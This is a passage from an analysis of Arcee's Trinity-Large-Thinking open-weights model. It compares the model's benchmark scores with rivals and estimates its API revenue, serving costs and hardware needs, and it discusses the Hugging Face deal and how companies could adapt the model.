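| Test | What it asks the model to do | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | Carry out everyday jobs as a personal assistant | 91.9 | 93.3 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 84.8 |
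| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real problems in Python software | 63.2 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 70.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 76.3 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions on many academic subjects | 83.4 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 87.1 |
| τ² Airline | Handle an airline's customer service | 88.0 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| τ² Telecom | Solve phone customers' technical problems | 94.7 | 92.1 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 95.9 |
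| AIME 2025 | Solve competition math problems | 96.3 | 99.8 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 96.3 |
| BFCL v4 | Call the right software function with the right inputs | 70.1 | 77.0 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 52.3 | 53.1 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 70.2 |

Trinity beat Opus on the two customer-service tests and lost on the other seven. It beat all three Chinese models only on PinchBench and the airline test. It had the lowest score of the five models on software repair, science and following instructions.

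The gap in software repair is the most serious for a model meant to work on its own. Trinity fixed about 316 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, while Opus fixed about 378. That difference is too large to be luck, and Arcee's table uses the same agent program for every model. On GPQA-Diamond, Trinity got more than twice as many questions wrong as Opus.

Arcee had expected to trail in coding. Atkins wrote in his announcement that, given its money and schedule, the company had not thought it could produce the best open coding model overnight. It aimed instead for agents that stay coherent over many steps and use tools carefully. The scores fit that plan except on IFBench, which tests instruction following, one of the abilities Arcee had set out to improve.

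Published accounts give Trinity's τ² score as either 88 or 94.7 because τ² is a set of tests, and Trinity scored 88 on the airline part and 94.7 on the telecom part. The model card's highlights list 94.7 as the score on "τ²-Bench" without mentioning that it covers only telecom, where GLM-5 and Kimi scored higher. Trinity led on the airline part, but that part has only 50 tasks, so its six-point lead over Opus amounts to three tasks.

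The highlights also include a score of 98.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, but the full table has no row for that test. The only 98.2 in the table is GLM-5's telecom score, so the LiveCodeBench figure could be a copying error.

### What PinchBench can show

Trinity's reputation as a rival to Opus rests mainly on PinchBench, where it came second, 1.4 points behind the leader. Atkins's announcement paired that result with a price about 96 percent lower. PinchBench measures how well a model runs OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Kilo Code, which sells a hosted version of OpenClaw, made the test to help its customers choose among more than 500 models.

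According to Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing*, the test has 23 tasks. They include responding to a greeting, creating a calendar entry, writing a 500-word blog post, declining a meeting politely, sorting emails by urgency and remembering a fact from an earlier session. Simple programs grade some tasks, for instance by checking that a file exists and contains the right date. Claude Opus grades written work against a list of criteria, and some tasks combine both methods. If Opus prefers its own style of writing, this would count against Trinity.

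With 23 tasks of equal weight, each is worth 4.3 points. Trinity was therefore behind Opus by about a third of one task.

The scores also vary from one run to the next. Wizwand's *Real-World Agent on PinchBench*, a list from March 2026, gives each model's best run and its average:

| Model | Best run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.5 | 81.6 |
| KAT-Coder-V2 | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4 | 82.3 |
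| MiniMax-M2.7 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 75.9 |
| GLM-5 | 86.4 | 80.3 |

GPT-5.4 ranks first by best run and fourth by average, while Opus ranks third by best run and first by average. Arcee's figure for GLM-5 is 86.4, the same as the best run here, so Arcee was probably comparing best runs. That method favors models with more runs, which have more chances at a lucky score. Opus scored 87.4 in this list and 93.3 in Arcee's table. Whatever the cause, that difference is four times the gap between Opus and Trinity.

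Wizwand's *Task Performance Evaluation on PinchBench v1.2.0*, from April, lists a best score of 90.1 for a copy of GLM-5 that stored its parameters in 4 bits and 87.7 for an 8-bit copy. Reducing precision normally makes a model slightly worse, so a difference of two or three points on this test may mean nothing. PinchBench can still detect large differences in ability, since GLM-4.7-Flash, a much smaller model, averaged about 81 and the 8-bit GLM-5 averaged 87.

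The result is good evidence that Trinity could handle routine assistant work about as well as Opus. It doesn't show that the two models were rivals more broadly, because most of the tasks are too easy to show what a stronger model can do. Opus was clearly ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a harder test made up of 500 software problems. Kilo Code later expanded PinchBench to 148 tasks. Its *PinchBench 2.0 is here* says version 2.0 also lets users see how much each model's results vary.

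### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on many models, got results close to Arcee's. Design for Online's *Arcee AI* (2026), an entry in an online model directory, reproduces Artificial Analysis's scores from that spring. Trinity scored 75.2 percent on GPQA-Diamond, about a point less than Arcee had reported, and 56.3 on IFBench, four points more. On τ², where Artificial Analysis uses the telecom part, it scored 90.1, while Arcee had reported 94.7. Arcee's figures were broadly accurate, but its choice of tests made the model look stronger than it was.

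Trinity scored 31.9 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. The table compares it with the leaders at the end of April, as listed in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The three open models are Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all Chinese. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, and Terminal-Bench Hard tests whether a model can complete jobs by typing commands into a computer.

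| Test | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Three best open models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 32 | 52–54 | 57 | 60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15% | 34–36% | 45% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 23% | 43–46% | 54% | 61% |

The result on Terminal-Bench Hard is especially disappointing because it tests agentic work, which Arcee built the model to do. Trinity did well at customer service and office work but completed only half as many of these harder tasks as the best open models.

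The comparison is a little unfair to Trinity because the three Chinese models in the table had come out only a week earlier and each has at least a trillion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B, which was already available in March, is a fairer comparison. It has less than a third of Trinity's parameters and uses fewer per token (about 10 billion), yet Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 42, so size can't explain why Trinity was behind.

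Trinity was roughly a year behind the best models. In the spring of 2025, the best open model scored 22 on the index and the best closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 35. Trinity's score of 32 would have led the open models at that time by 10 points.

Trinity-Large-Thinking was also weak at reasoning over long texts, scoring only 33 percent on Artificial Analysis's test. On an easier task, the base model had almost always found facts hidden in texts of 256,000 tokens.

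A second testing company, Vals AI, judged the model more harshly. Its *Trinity Large Thinking* reports a score of 18 percent on an index of professional work, with a margin of error of 4 points, and ranks the model 61st of 67. Vals AI used Arcee's own servers but set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.3. Arcee recommends 0.45 to 0.6, so the test may have put Trinity at a slight disadvantage, but the setting is unlikely to account for such a low rank.

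### The claim to the strongest open model outside China

The only other open models in Arcee's score table were Chinese, so the table could not establish Atkins's claim that Trinity was "on many axes" the strongest open model from outside China. Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, noted at the time that the claim seemed to be based on the table's comparisons.

Two American open models already available scored higher than Trinity on the Intelligence Index. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 36, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then about eight months old, scored 33. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released around the same time as Trinity, scored 39.2 in a June comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026). All three are far smaller than Trinity. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis named Gemma and Nemotron the two best open models from outside China.

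The gap of one or two points between Trinity and gpt-oss-120b is too small to matter much, but the gap between Trinity and Gemma is large enough to matter. Atkins's statement was probably wrong as a claim about overall ability when he made it, though "on many axes" allows a narrower reading. Trinity may have been the best non-Chinese open model for customer service or for running OpenClaw, but Arcee published no comparison to show this. VentureBeat took the narrower view when it called Trinity "a legitimate frontier contender" based on tests for agents.

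Any remaining case for the broader claim ended in June, when Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored about 48, some 16 points more than Trinity. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* says it has roughly 550 billion parameters, with 55 billion active. Nemotron therefore does about four times as much computation per token as Trinity, so Arcee could still argue that Trinity was lighter to run.

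By late 2026, several other American companies had released open models of Trinity's size or larger. In July, Thinking Machines Lab released a model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). In October, Reflection AI released the weights and post-training recipes for its Beam model (Deutscher, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, 2026).

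### Where the model stands in late 2026

The April comparison with Opus 4.6 is now mainly of historical interest, because Anthropic released Opus 4.7 by the end of that month, followed by 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Some of the tests are also out of date. Trinity was 13 points behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA, which Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described in May as "clearly saturated," meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them.

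In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Arcee AI* still listed only one Arcee model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, and its score had fallen to 11. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had revised the index to version 4.3.2, which no longer included GPQA-Diamond, τ² or IFBench, three tests on which Trinity had scored well above its average. The new tests involve longer office tasks and more difficult computer work.

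A score of 11 is low for that version. *Model Comparison*, from LLMBase, another online directory, puts Trinity 44.4 points behind Claude Opus 5 on what appears to be the same index, which would give Opus 5 about 55.

Artificial Analysis replaced the index again on October 27 with version 5, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, warns that differences between scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The version 5 score he gives for Mistral Large 4, 26.0, therefore can't be compared with Trinity's 11 or its earlier 32.

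Small open models have improved so much that Trinity's size has become a disadvantage. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, 20 points above Trinity's result from the spring. Willison (2026) noted in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* that Qwen's score was within a point of open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The index may have changed between spring and August, but its revisions had lowered Trinity's score, so the real gap is unlikely to be smaller. At 16 bits per parameter, the Qwen model takes up about 54 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, while Trinity needs a server with eight of them even at reduced precision.

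## Selling access to the model by the token

Arcee's most direct way to earn money from Trinity was to run the model on its own servers and sell access through an API, a paid connection between a customer's software and the model. Sellers charge less for input tokens, which the model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes. Input costs less to process because processors can work on thousands of input tokens at once but have to produce output tokens one after another. To earn back the cost of its models, Arcee would need $20 million in revenue beyond what it spent on processors.

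Suppose an agent sends Trinity-Large-Thinking 90,000 tokens of code and instructions and gets back 10,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, which counts as output. At $0.25 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens, the customer pays 2.25 cents for the input and 0.9 cents for the output, a total of 3.15 cents.

### The published prices

Published output prices for Trinity-Large-Thinking range from $0.80 to $0.90, depending on the seller and date. Atkins gave $0.90 at the April launch. By August 13, Arcee AI's *Arcee Open Models API* (2026) listed output at $0.80 and input at $0.25.

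AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, found the $0.85 output price on OpenRouter in April, alongside an input price of $0.22. In late August, OpenRouter's page *Trinity Large Thinking* listed two hosts, Arcee and Parasail, and two pairs of prices, without labeling which pair belonged to which host. One pair, $0.25 and $0.80, matches Arcee's own price list, so the other pair, $0.22 and $0.85, must be Parasail's.

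Arcee no longer has a price for Trinity. In late November, Arcee AI's *Trinity Family* marked all three Trinity models "Not Hosted." Vercel's *Trinity Large Thinking*, a page on another marketplace, still showed $0.25 and $0.90 that month, probably the launch prices.

### 3.37 trillion free tokens

The usage figure Arcee and its partners cite most often is the 3.37 trillion tokens that Preview processed on OpenRouter in its first two months. Atkins said it had also become the most used open model in the US, and the fourth most used globally, in OpenRouter's collection for the OpenClaw agent. NVIDIA wrote that Preview had "validated market demand."

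The preview showed demand for the model when it was free. In March, OpenRouter's *Trinity Large Preview (free)* (2026) listed the model at $0 for both input and output, and Atkins wrote on April 1 that Arcee was keeping it free, though on less hardware. Arcee therefore earned nothing on nearly all, and perhaps all, of the 3.37 trillion tokens.

Paid use was far smaller than free use. Preview's free traffic averaged about 370 billion tokens a week. In May, OpenRouter's *Trinity Large Preview* (2026) listed a paid version, priced at $0.15 for input and $0.45 for output, with 1.58 billion tokens a week. OpenRouter showed 3.8 billion a week for Trinity-Large-Thinking, about 1 percent of Preview's earlier free average.

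That comparison exaggerates the drop in interest, because people could still avoid paying. The free Preview stayed up until May 30, according to OpenRouter, and Design for Online's *Trinity Large Thinking (free)* (2026) also lists a free version of the reasoning model. But the comparison shows how few users chose to pay while a free version was available.

Trinity-Large-Thinking had started better. NVIDIA reports 55.2 billion tokens on Kilo Code and 25.6 billion on OpenClaw in less than three weeks. If the two counts don't overlap, customers paid launch prices for every token, and 90 percent of the tokens were input, those 80.8 billion tokens brought in about $25,000. Even if every token was output, they would have brought in only $73,000.

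### How many tokens it would take to earn back $20 million

The revenue from an API depends on the number of tokens, the two prices and the share of tokens that are input:

revenue = tokens × (input share × input price + output share × output price)

Agents send a model many more tokens than they receive, because they resend the history of a job at every step. If 90 percent of the tokens are input, the launch prices average $0.315 per million tokens. At those prices, Preview's 3.37 trillion tokens would have brought in about $1.06 million, with $758,000 from input and $303,000 from output. To reach $20 million, Arcee would have had to sell about 63 trillion tokens, which would have taken more than three years at Preview's pace.

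| Assumption | Average price per million tokens | Revenue from 3.37 trillion tokens | Tokens needed for $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch prices, 90% input | $0.315 | $1.06 million | 63 trillion |
| Launch prices, 98% input | $0.263 | $0.89 million | 76 trillion |
| Launch prices, 50% input | $0.575 | $1.94 million | 35 trillion |
| Arcee's August prices, 90% input | $0.305 | $1.03 million | 66 trillion |
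| August prices, 90% input, two-thirds of it cached | $0.191 | $0.64 million | 105 trillion |
| Paid Preview prices, 90% input | $0.180 | $0.61 million | 111 trillion |
| Kimi K3's prices, 90% input | $4.20 | $14.2 million | 4.8 trillion |

Cached input is text that the server has recently processed for the same customer, such as the earlier steps of an agent's job. The server can reuse the stored results, so the price for cached input in OpenRouter's August listing was only $0.06 per million tokens. Agents were Trinity's main market, and they resend a lot of text, so the row with caching may be more realistic than the first row.

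All these figures are revenue before serving costs. If serving costs were half of revenue, Arcee would need to sell 127 trillion tokens at the launch prices instead of 63 trillion.

The mix of input and output tokens changes the answer by about a factor of two, but the price can change it much more. In August, Arcee itself sold access to Kimi K3, another open model, for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a seller can charge dollars rather than cents for a model with open weights. Arcee charged so little for Trinity because a large part of the model's appeal was that it was cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6.

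### What it costs to run the model

Trinity needs less computation per token because it uses only about 13 billion of its 398 billion parameters at a time. At two operations per active parameter, processing a token takes about 26 billion operations. Using all the parameters would take about 796 billion, roughly 31 times as many.

The server still has to hold all the parameters, though, and they take up 796 gigabytes at 16 bits each. CloudPrice's *Arcee Trinity Large Thinking* estimates that a server needs 957 gigabytes, about a fifth more, to leave room for working memory. Arcee runs the model on the open-source software vLLM, whose guide, *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, defaults to a server with eight H200s, which costs the same whether it has one customer or hundreds.

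A sparse model also runs most efficiently with many simultaneous users. To generate a token, the processors must read the chosen experts' parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A single user's token uses only 4 of the 256 experts in a layer. If 64 users each generate a token at once and the router spreads the tokens evenly and independently, together they use about 63 percent of the experts, and 256 users use 98 percent. With 256 users, the server reads almost the whole model at every step, but all of them share that read.

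The table shows how many tokens an eight-processor server has to process at Arcee's August prices to cover its rent, again with 90 percent input and no caching. The first row uses an assumed rate of $3 an hour for each H200, and the others use CloudPrice's on-demand rates from October.

| Server | Rent per hour | Tokens per second needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s at $3 each | $24.00 | 21,900 |
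| Eight AMD MI300Xs at Microsoft Azure | $48.00 | 43,700 |
| Eight H200s at Amazon | $63.30 | 57,700 |

A busy server could probably do this. The H200s would use between 7 and 19 percent of their rated speed for the basic arithmetic, though attention would add considerable work on long texts. Arcee had also worked on its serving software. NVIDIA describes speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens with little computation and the full model checks them together, and routing that sends a returning request to a server that still stores its earlier text.

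Arcee's problem was finding enough customers to keep even one server busy. OpenRouter recorded 3.8 billion tokens a week in May, or about 6,300 per second. At OpenRouter's listed prices, those tokens were worth about $1,100 a week, and Parasail may have received some of that money. Running one server at $24 an hour costs about $4,000 a week. At this rate of sales, Arcee would take more than 350 years to collect $20 million, even if the servers were free.

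OpenRouter's count leaves out customers who bought from Arcee directly or through other marketplaces, so Arcee's total sales were higher. Recovering $20 million within a month would have required sales thousands of times higher than OpenRouter's count, and recovering it in two years would have required sales about 180 times higher.

Storing the parameters in fewer bits would lower the minimum cost. vLLM's *Arcee AI* lists a version in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, at 239 gigabytes. That version would fit on two H200s at $6 an hour, a cost that May's sales on OpenRouter would just have covered. Nvidia reported that Arcee was testing the format.

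The free Preview was expensive to run by comparison. It processed an average of about 610,000 tokens per second, and Atkins wrote that the usage hit Arcee's GPUs "like a freight train." Assuming each server handled 40,000 tokens per second, Arcee needed about 15 servers, at a cost of roughly $560,000 over two months. That was a reasonable price for publicity and a thorough test of the servers, but a lot for a company with about $10 million left.

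### Competing with other hosts

Anyone with a large enough server can sell the same model. AI Engineer's *Local Models* lists Trinity's license as OpenMDW-1.1 rather than Apache 2.0, but both allow commercial hosting without a separate agreement. A rival host also has no training costs to recover. If serving a million tokens costs $0.20, a host that charges $0.25 makes a profit of five cents. With the same margin, Arcee would need to sell 400 trillion tokens to earn back $20 million.

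A developer can protect itself by selling access to a new model for a few weeks before it releases the weights. Arcee gave up this advantage by releasing the weights of Trinity-Large-Thinking on the day it began selling access. AI CERTs reported in April that DigitalOcean, a cloud company, was already offering the model at the same prices as OpenRouter. Holding back the weights would have brought in some extra revenue, but probably not much, judging by later sales figures.

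Parasail undercut Arcee only slightly. It charged less for input and, by August, more for output, so it was cheaper for any customer whose tokens were more than 62.5 percent input. For an agent whose tokens were 90 percent input, Parasail was 7 percent cheaper. At Arcee's launch prices, Parasail would have been cheaper for everyone, which may be why Arcee cut its output price.

Arcee could also try to run the model better than its competitors. In the August snapshot, the host with Arcee's prices had 100 percent uptime and produced 82 tokens per second, while the other had 0 percent uptime. This favors Arcee, though one snapshot can't show which host was usually more reliable. Neurohive cites a test by Arcee in which Trinity ran two to three times as fast as models of similar size. Much of that speed presumably comes from Trinity's sparse design, which every host gets with the weights.

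Arcee's terms of use define a "Model Provider Agreement," under which Arcee lets another company's customers use its models. Such an agreement could be another source of income if it includes a fee, but a host that downloads the open weights doesn't need an agreement.

The best argument for running an API at a loss is that it can lead to larger sales. A developer might spend a few dollars on Trinity, find that it works and later ask Arcee for a custom version. Arcee has not published how many API users became larger customers, so this benefit is hard to value. The company can also learn from the traffic. In August, it said it wanted to see which models people chose for each task, and why, so that it could improve Trinity.

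Arcee used that explanation when it began selling other developers' models alongside its own. The table gives its August price list, with the average price when 90 percent of tokens are input.

| Model | Input | Output | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.15 |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | $0.25 | $0.80 | $0.31 |
| Inkling Small (Thinking Machines Lab) | $0.50 | $1.20 | $0.57 |
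| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $1.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $3.48 | $1.91 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $4.20 |

Arcee also offered DeepSeek V4 Flash at half the price of Trinity. Later that month, Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported that Z.ai would charge $0.15 and $0.50 for GLM-5.3-Flash, which belongs to the line of models McQuade said Arcee was chasing. That is 39 percent less than Trinity costs for the same mix of tokens.

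By November, Arcee AI's *Pricing* no longer listed Trinity. It listed only GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models, all of them Chinese, with GLM-5.3-Flash at the prices Z.ai had announced. Arcee had become the kind of host that makers of open models worry about, although it matched Z.ai's prices rather than undercutting them. This was odd for a company that had started training its own models partly because customers objected to Chinese ones. Running the models in the US may reassure customers about where their data goes, but they are still models trained by Chinese companies.

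*Arcee*, a page by Opper, which resells access to Arcee's API, describes the list as a stopgap until the next generation of Trinity is ready. That makes sense, since the servers can earn money from models that people already want. In November, OpenRouter showed neither a host nor a price for Trinity-Large-Thinking. This may be a display fault, but if other hosts had also dropped the model, weak demand was a greater danger to Arcee than losing customers to them.

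Open weights protect the customers Trinity had. Arcee AI's *Deprecation Policy* lets the company retire an ordinary hosted model with only five business days' notice, or a widely used one with 30 days' notice, but promises that the weights will stay available to download.

### The Hugging Face deal

On June 9, 2026, Arcee announced that it would use Hugging Face to store and distribute all its work, including open and private models, datasets and records of agents performing tasks. Atkins (2026), in *Why we made Hugging Face the home for everything we build*, called this a "multi-million-dollar strategic partnership" but did not say who was paying.

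The customer was almost certainly Arcee. The service he describes is Hugging Face Buckets, which charges by the terabyte. Plushcap's *Arcee becomes the first major American AI lab to replace AWS S3*, a summary of Hugging Face's own announcement, describes Arcee's move there from Amazon's storage service. Arcee is paying for the storage, so the millions are an expense, not income from Trinity.

Neither company has published the length of the contract or a breakdown of the price. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists public storage from $12 per terabyte a month. At that rate, $1 million a year would pay for about 6,900 terabytes, while a 16-bit copy of Trinity Large takes up 0.8 terabytes and would cost about $10 a month to store. The deal therefore probably runs for several years, allows for much larger collections of data, or includes services besides storage.

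The Hugging Face deal appealed to Arcee mainly because it let the company train wherever GPUs were cheapest. Cloud companies usually charge customers to move data out, which makes it expensive to store files with one company and rent GPUs from another. Hugging Face's price covers those transfers, as well as downloads by users. Atkins wrote that the arrangement would also save work for a research team of 14. The deal makes Trinity easier to find and download, but Arcee earns nothing from a download unless the user later pays for something else.

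## Adapting the model for companies, and what open weights let them check

Before Trinity, Arcee made its money by adapting models for individual companies, and it planned to return to that work once it had its own models. Its revenue was $2 million in the summer of 2024. Atkins later told Interconnects that Trinity would have suffered if the team had kept working with "ten customers at once." If ten customers accounted for the $2 million, they paid an average of about $200,000 a year each. Arcee would have had to sell about 650 billion tokens at its August 2026 prices to earn $200,000. Recovering $20 million would take a hundred contracts of that size, before labor costs.

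### What Arcee sells to companies

Arcee post-trains a model for a customer's task, using the customer's own records. The model then runs on machines the customer controls. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes Arcee's early models as working entirely inside a client's virtual private cloud, a walled-off part of a cloud company's data center. In 2024, customers paid for an annual software license and for inference, and paid more for additional models.

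The best-documented customer is Guild Education, which runs a career advancement program. According to Arcee's case study, Guild didn't have the staff to build a model and found that OpenAI and Anthropic could not guarantee the privacy of its data. Arcee trained a small model on half a million conversations with Guild's career coaches. In a joint announcement by Arcee and Amazon, Guild's head of AI, Matthew Bishop, said his staff preferred the new model's answers to those of the alternatives more than 90 percent of the time. The alternatives included closed models that Guild had tuned or connected to a document search.

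A test by the customer's staff on the customer's own task is more useful to a buyer than a general benchmark. But the announcement doesn't state how many answers the staff compared or whether they knew which model had written each one.

It also says that an unnamed large financial company improved its "internal benchmark rankings" by 23 percent and cut deployment costs by 96 percent, and that an unnamed insurer improved performance by 63 percent and cut costs by 82 percent. These numbers are hard to interpret without a starting point. A 63 percent improvement could mean going from 30 percent of answers correct to 49, or from 55 to 90.

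Arcee AI also lists case studies with Activeloop, for which it adapted a model to patents, and Madeline & Co., which built a reasoning model. The work for Guild, the financial company and the insurer predates Trinity, so it shows that Arcee can sell customization, but not that Trinity Large has brought in customers.

Arcee's old business was hard to expand, partly because much of the work depended on each customer's circumstances. One customer might have prepaid for Amazon's cloud and another for Microsoft's, while a third needed Arcee to find it a cheaper server. Atkins said Arcee had tried to move away from this work because the company risked becoming a consultancy.

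Arcee wants to replace some of that labor with software. TBPN Digest's *Arcee AI launches 400B-parameter sovereign US language model* (2026), a summary of an interview with Atkins, describes tools that would let customers adapt a model themselves on hardware Arcee provides. In July 2025, McQuade announced business tools, including one to enforce a company's rules on what its model does and another to choose a suitable model for each request.

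Arcee's experience with MergeKit suggests that tools alone may be hard to sell. MergeKit combines the weights of several models into one, and Atkins called it by far the most popular software Arcee had released. The company tried charging larger businesses for it, then went back to the original license. Atkins explained that a customer could pay Arcee thousands of dollars or have a researcher "recreate it in a week," and Lambert thought it would take a day. Arcee therefore has to sell something harder to copy along with its tools, such as the hardware, its experience or the data behind Trinity.

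### Choosing a checkpoint

An insurer that wants to adapt Trinity Large to read claim files and draft letters to customers has to start from one of the four versions Arcee has released.

| Checkpoint | Training so far | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueBase | 10 trillion tokens | Research, or heavy retraining | Unfinished, and can't follow instructions reliably |
| Base | All 17 trillion tokens | A subject Trinity hardly knows | The customer must supply all the post-training |
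| Preview | Base plus light post-training | Quick, direct answers | Weaker on difficult tasks |
| Thinking | Base plus two months of further post-training | Multi-step work with other software | Slower, because it writes out its reasoning |

The insurer should probably start with Thinking. Atkins told Interconnects that the finished model would be a fine starting point for most jobs, and gave the example of an agent that makes 30 searches before it answers. If the letters are routine, Preview may be good enough and would cost less to run because it writes no reasoning.

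Base makes sense when the finished model lacks knowledge that a few thousand examples can't supply, such as knowledge of the programming languages Atkins mentioned, which appear in very little of the training text. But the company then has to supply the general post-training that Base never had. Arcee's post-training dataset for Trinity Large had 230 billion tokens. If the insurer had 100,000 claim files of 5,000 tokens each, its dataset would have 500 million tokens, about 0.2 percent as many. A model post-trained only on those files might write a good claims letter but fail to shorten it to one page when asked.

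TrueBase is a copy of the model from before annealing, the stage toward the end of training when Arcee lowered the learning rate to let the model settle. Because it hasn't settled, it is a natural starting point for further training on a huge amount of new text. Atkins told VentureBeat that it was already one of the best base models in the world. But it missed 7 trillion tokens of training, including most of the extra math, science and code. Making up that training on Arcee's cluster would cost about $2.7 million at $4 per GPU-hour, so TrueBase suits a research laboratory far better than an insurer.

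Arcee has an advantage over its customers in adapting both base models because it has the original training data. Training a model further on new text can make it forget old skills, and mixing in some of the original data helps prevent this. Lambert pointed out that anyone can do this with his institute's OLMo models, because their data is public. Arcee hasn't published Trinity's data, so customers need either substitute data or Arcee's help to do the same. Atkins said that knowing which data was used late in pre-training also helps Arcee decide what to train the model on next.

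### Preparing examples and training on them

The insurer's old letters are an obvious source of examples, but they may contain mistakes and outdated rules, which the model would learn. They also contain personal information, which the model could later repeat to the wrong customer. Someone has to remove the mistakes, outdated rules and personal information before training begins.

The letters also contain only the finished text, not the reasoning behind it, so training on them alone could teach the model to stop reasoning. The insurer could have its staff write out the reasoning or have another model generate it, but the format has to be consistent. Atkins warned against mixing examples from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, which each handle reasoning slightly differently.

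Training also takes far more memory than running the model. With the common AdamW optimizer, a typical setup stores about 16 bytes for each parameter it trains: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. Training all of Trinity Large's parameters this way would take about 6.4 terabytes, or at least six servers with eight H200s each, not counting the memory for the text.

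Arcee's Spectrum method reduces the memory needed by training only selected parts of the model. The insurer would need about 1.35 terabytes of memory to train a tenth of the parameters, which fits on two servers. Atkins told VentureBeat in 2024 that Spectrum cut training time by up to 42 percent and reduced forgetting, though he was describing work on much smaller models.

Forgetting remained a concern with Trinity Large. Three days before its fine-tuning began, one of Arcee's researchers found a promising way to reduce forgetting, but Atkins left the method out because the team had not tested it enough. A customer that trains the model too long on claims letters could therefore damage its other abilities without noticing.

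Reinforcement learning adds a problem specific to mixture-of-experts models. Varun Singh told Interconnects that the program that generates practice answers and the program that adjusts the weights sometimes send the same token to different experts. Training then adjusts experts that didn't produce the answer, which can make training unstable.

### Testing and deployment

To test the adapted model, the insurer should set aside some claim files before training, because a good score on files used in training may only show that the model memorized them. The insurer also needs enough files to compare versions reliably. If 90 of 100 letters are acceptable, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent, so another version with 86 acceptable letters may be just as good.

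The insurer should run the original model on the same test, because the customization may have added nothing. It also needs to check abilities it didn't train, such as declining to discuss another customer's claim.

A model that passes these tests can still fail when the insurer installs it. vLLM's setup guide, *arcee-ai/Trinity-Large-Thinking*, lists several such problems. If one setting is missing, the model's request to look up a policy arrives as ordinary text and no software carries it out. The insurer's program also has to send the model's reasoning back to it after each step, and Arcee AI warns on the model card that the name of the field for this reasoning can differ between versions of vLLM. The insurer should therefore repeat its tests on the installed system.

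### The hardware needed to run it

The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. Trinity's 398 billion parameters take up 796 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, 398 gigabytes at 8 bits, and 199 gigabytes at 4 bits. The table shows how much memory would be left on three kinds of server, each with eight processors.

| Precision | Weights | Left on H100s (640 GB) | Left on H200s (1,128 GB) | Left on B200s (1,440 GB) |
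|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 796 GB | Doesn't fit | 332 GB | 644 GB |
| 8 bits | 398 GB | 242 GB | 730 GB | 1,042 GB |
| 4 bits | 199 GB | 441 GB | 929 GB | 1,241 GB |

The remaining memory holds the texts the server is working on. Based on the layer sizes in the technical report, one text of 262,144 tokens takes up about 17 gigabytes at 16 bits. Eight H100s running the 8-bit model could handle at most 14 texts of that length at once, and eight H200s running the 16-bit model at most 19. The real limits are lower because the software also uses memory. Atkins said eight H100s would give good speed but serve somewhat fewer users at once.

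Real 4-bit files are also larger than 199 gigabytes. The NVFP4 version takes up 239 gigabytes, partly because the format stores a scaling factor for every 16 parameters. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can change the model's answers, so the insurer should test the compressed version it plans to use.

Vultr, a cloud company, offers a configuration of B200s with 1,440 gigabytes of memory. Both Vultr and the vLLM guide list a maximum text length of about 262,000 tokens, half the 512K that Arcee gives on the model card. A customer that needs the full length should check that its host supports it.

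### When to buy a smaller model

Running Trinity Large on eight H200s costs about $210,000 a year at $3 an hour per processor. Trinity Mini takes up 52 gigabytes at 16 bits and fits on a single H200, which costs about $26,000 a year. To justify the larger model, a company would have to get an extra $184,000 a year in value from it.

Atkins expected the smaller models to be the better investment for many customers. He told Interconnects that Arcee would "shine" with them in the long run, because companies can save so much by tuning a small model for a particular job. Even if Trinity Large were excellent at processing invoices, for example, a customer might not want to host 400 billion parameters. Arcee could have Large process thousands of invoices and then train Mini or Nano on the results, a method called distillation.

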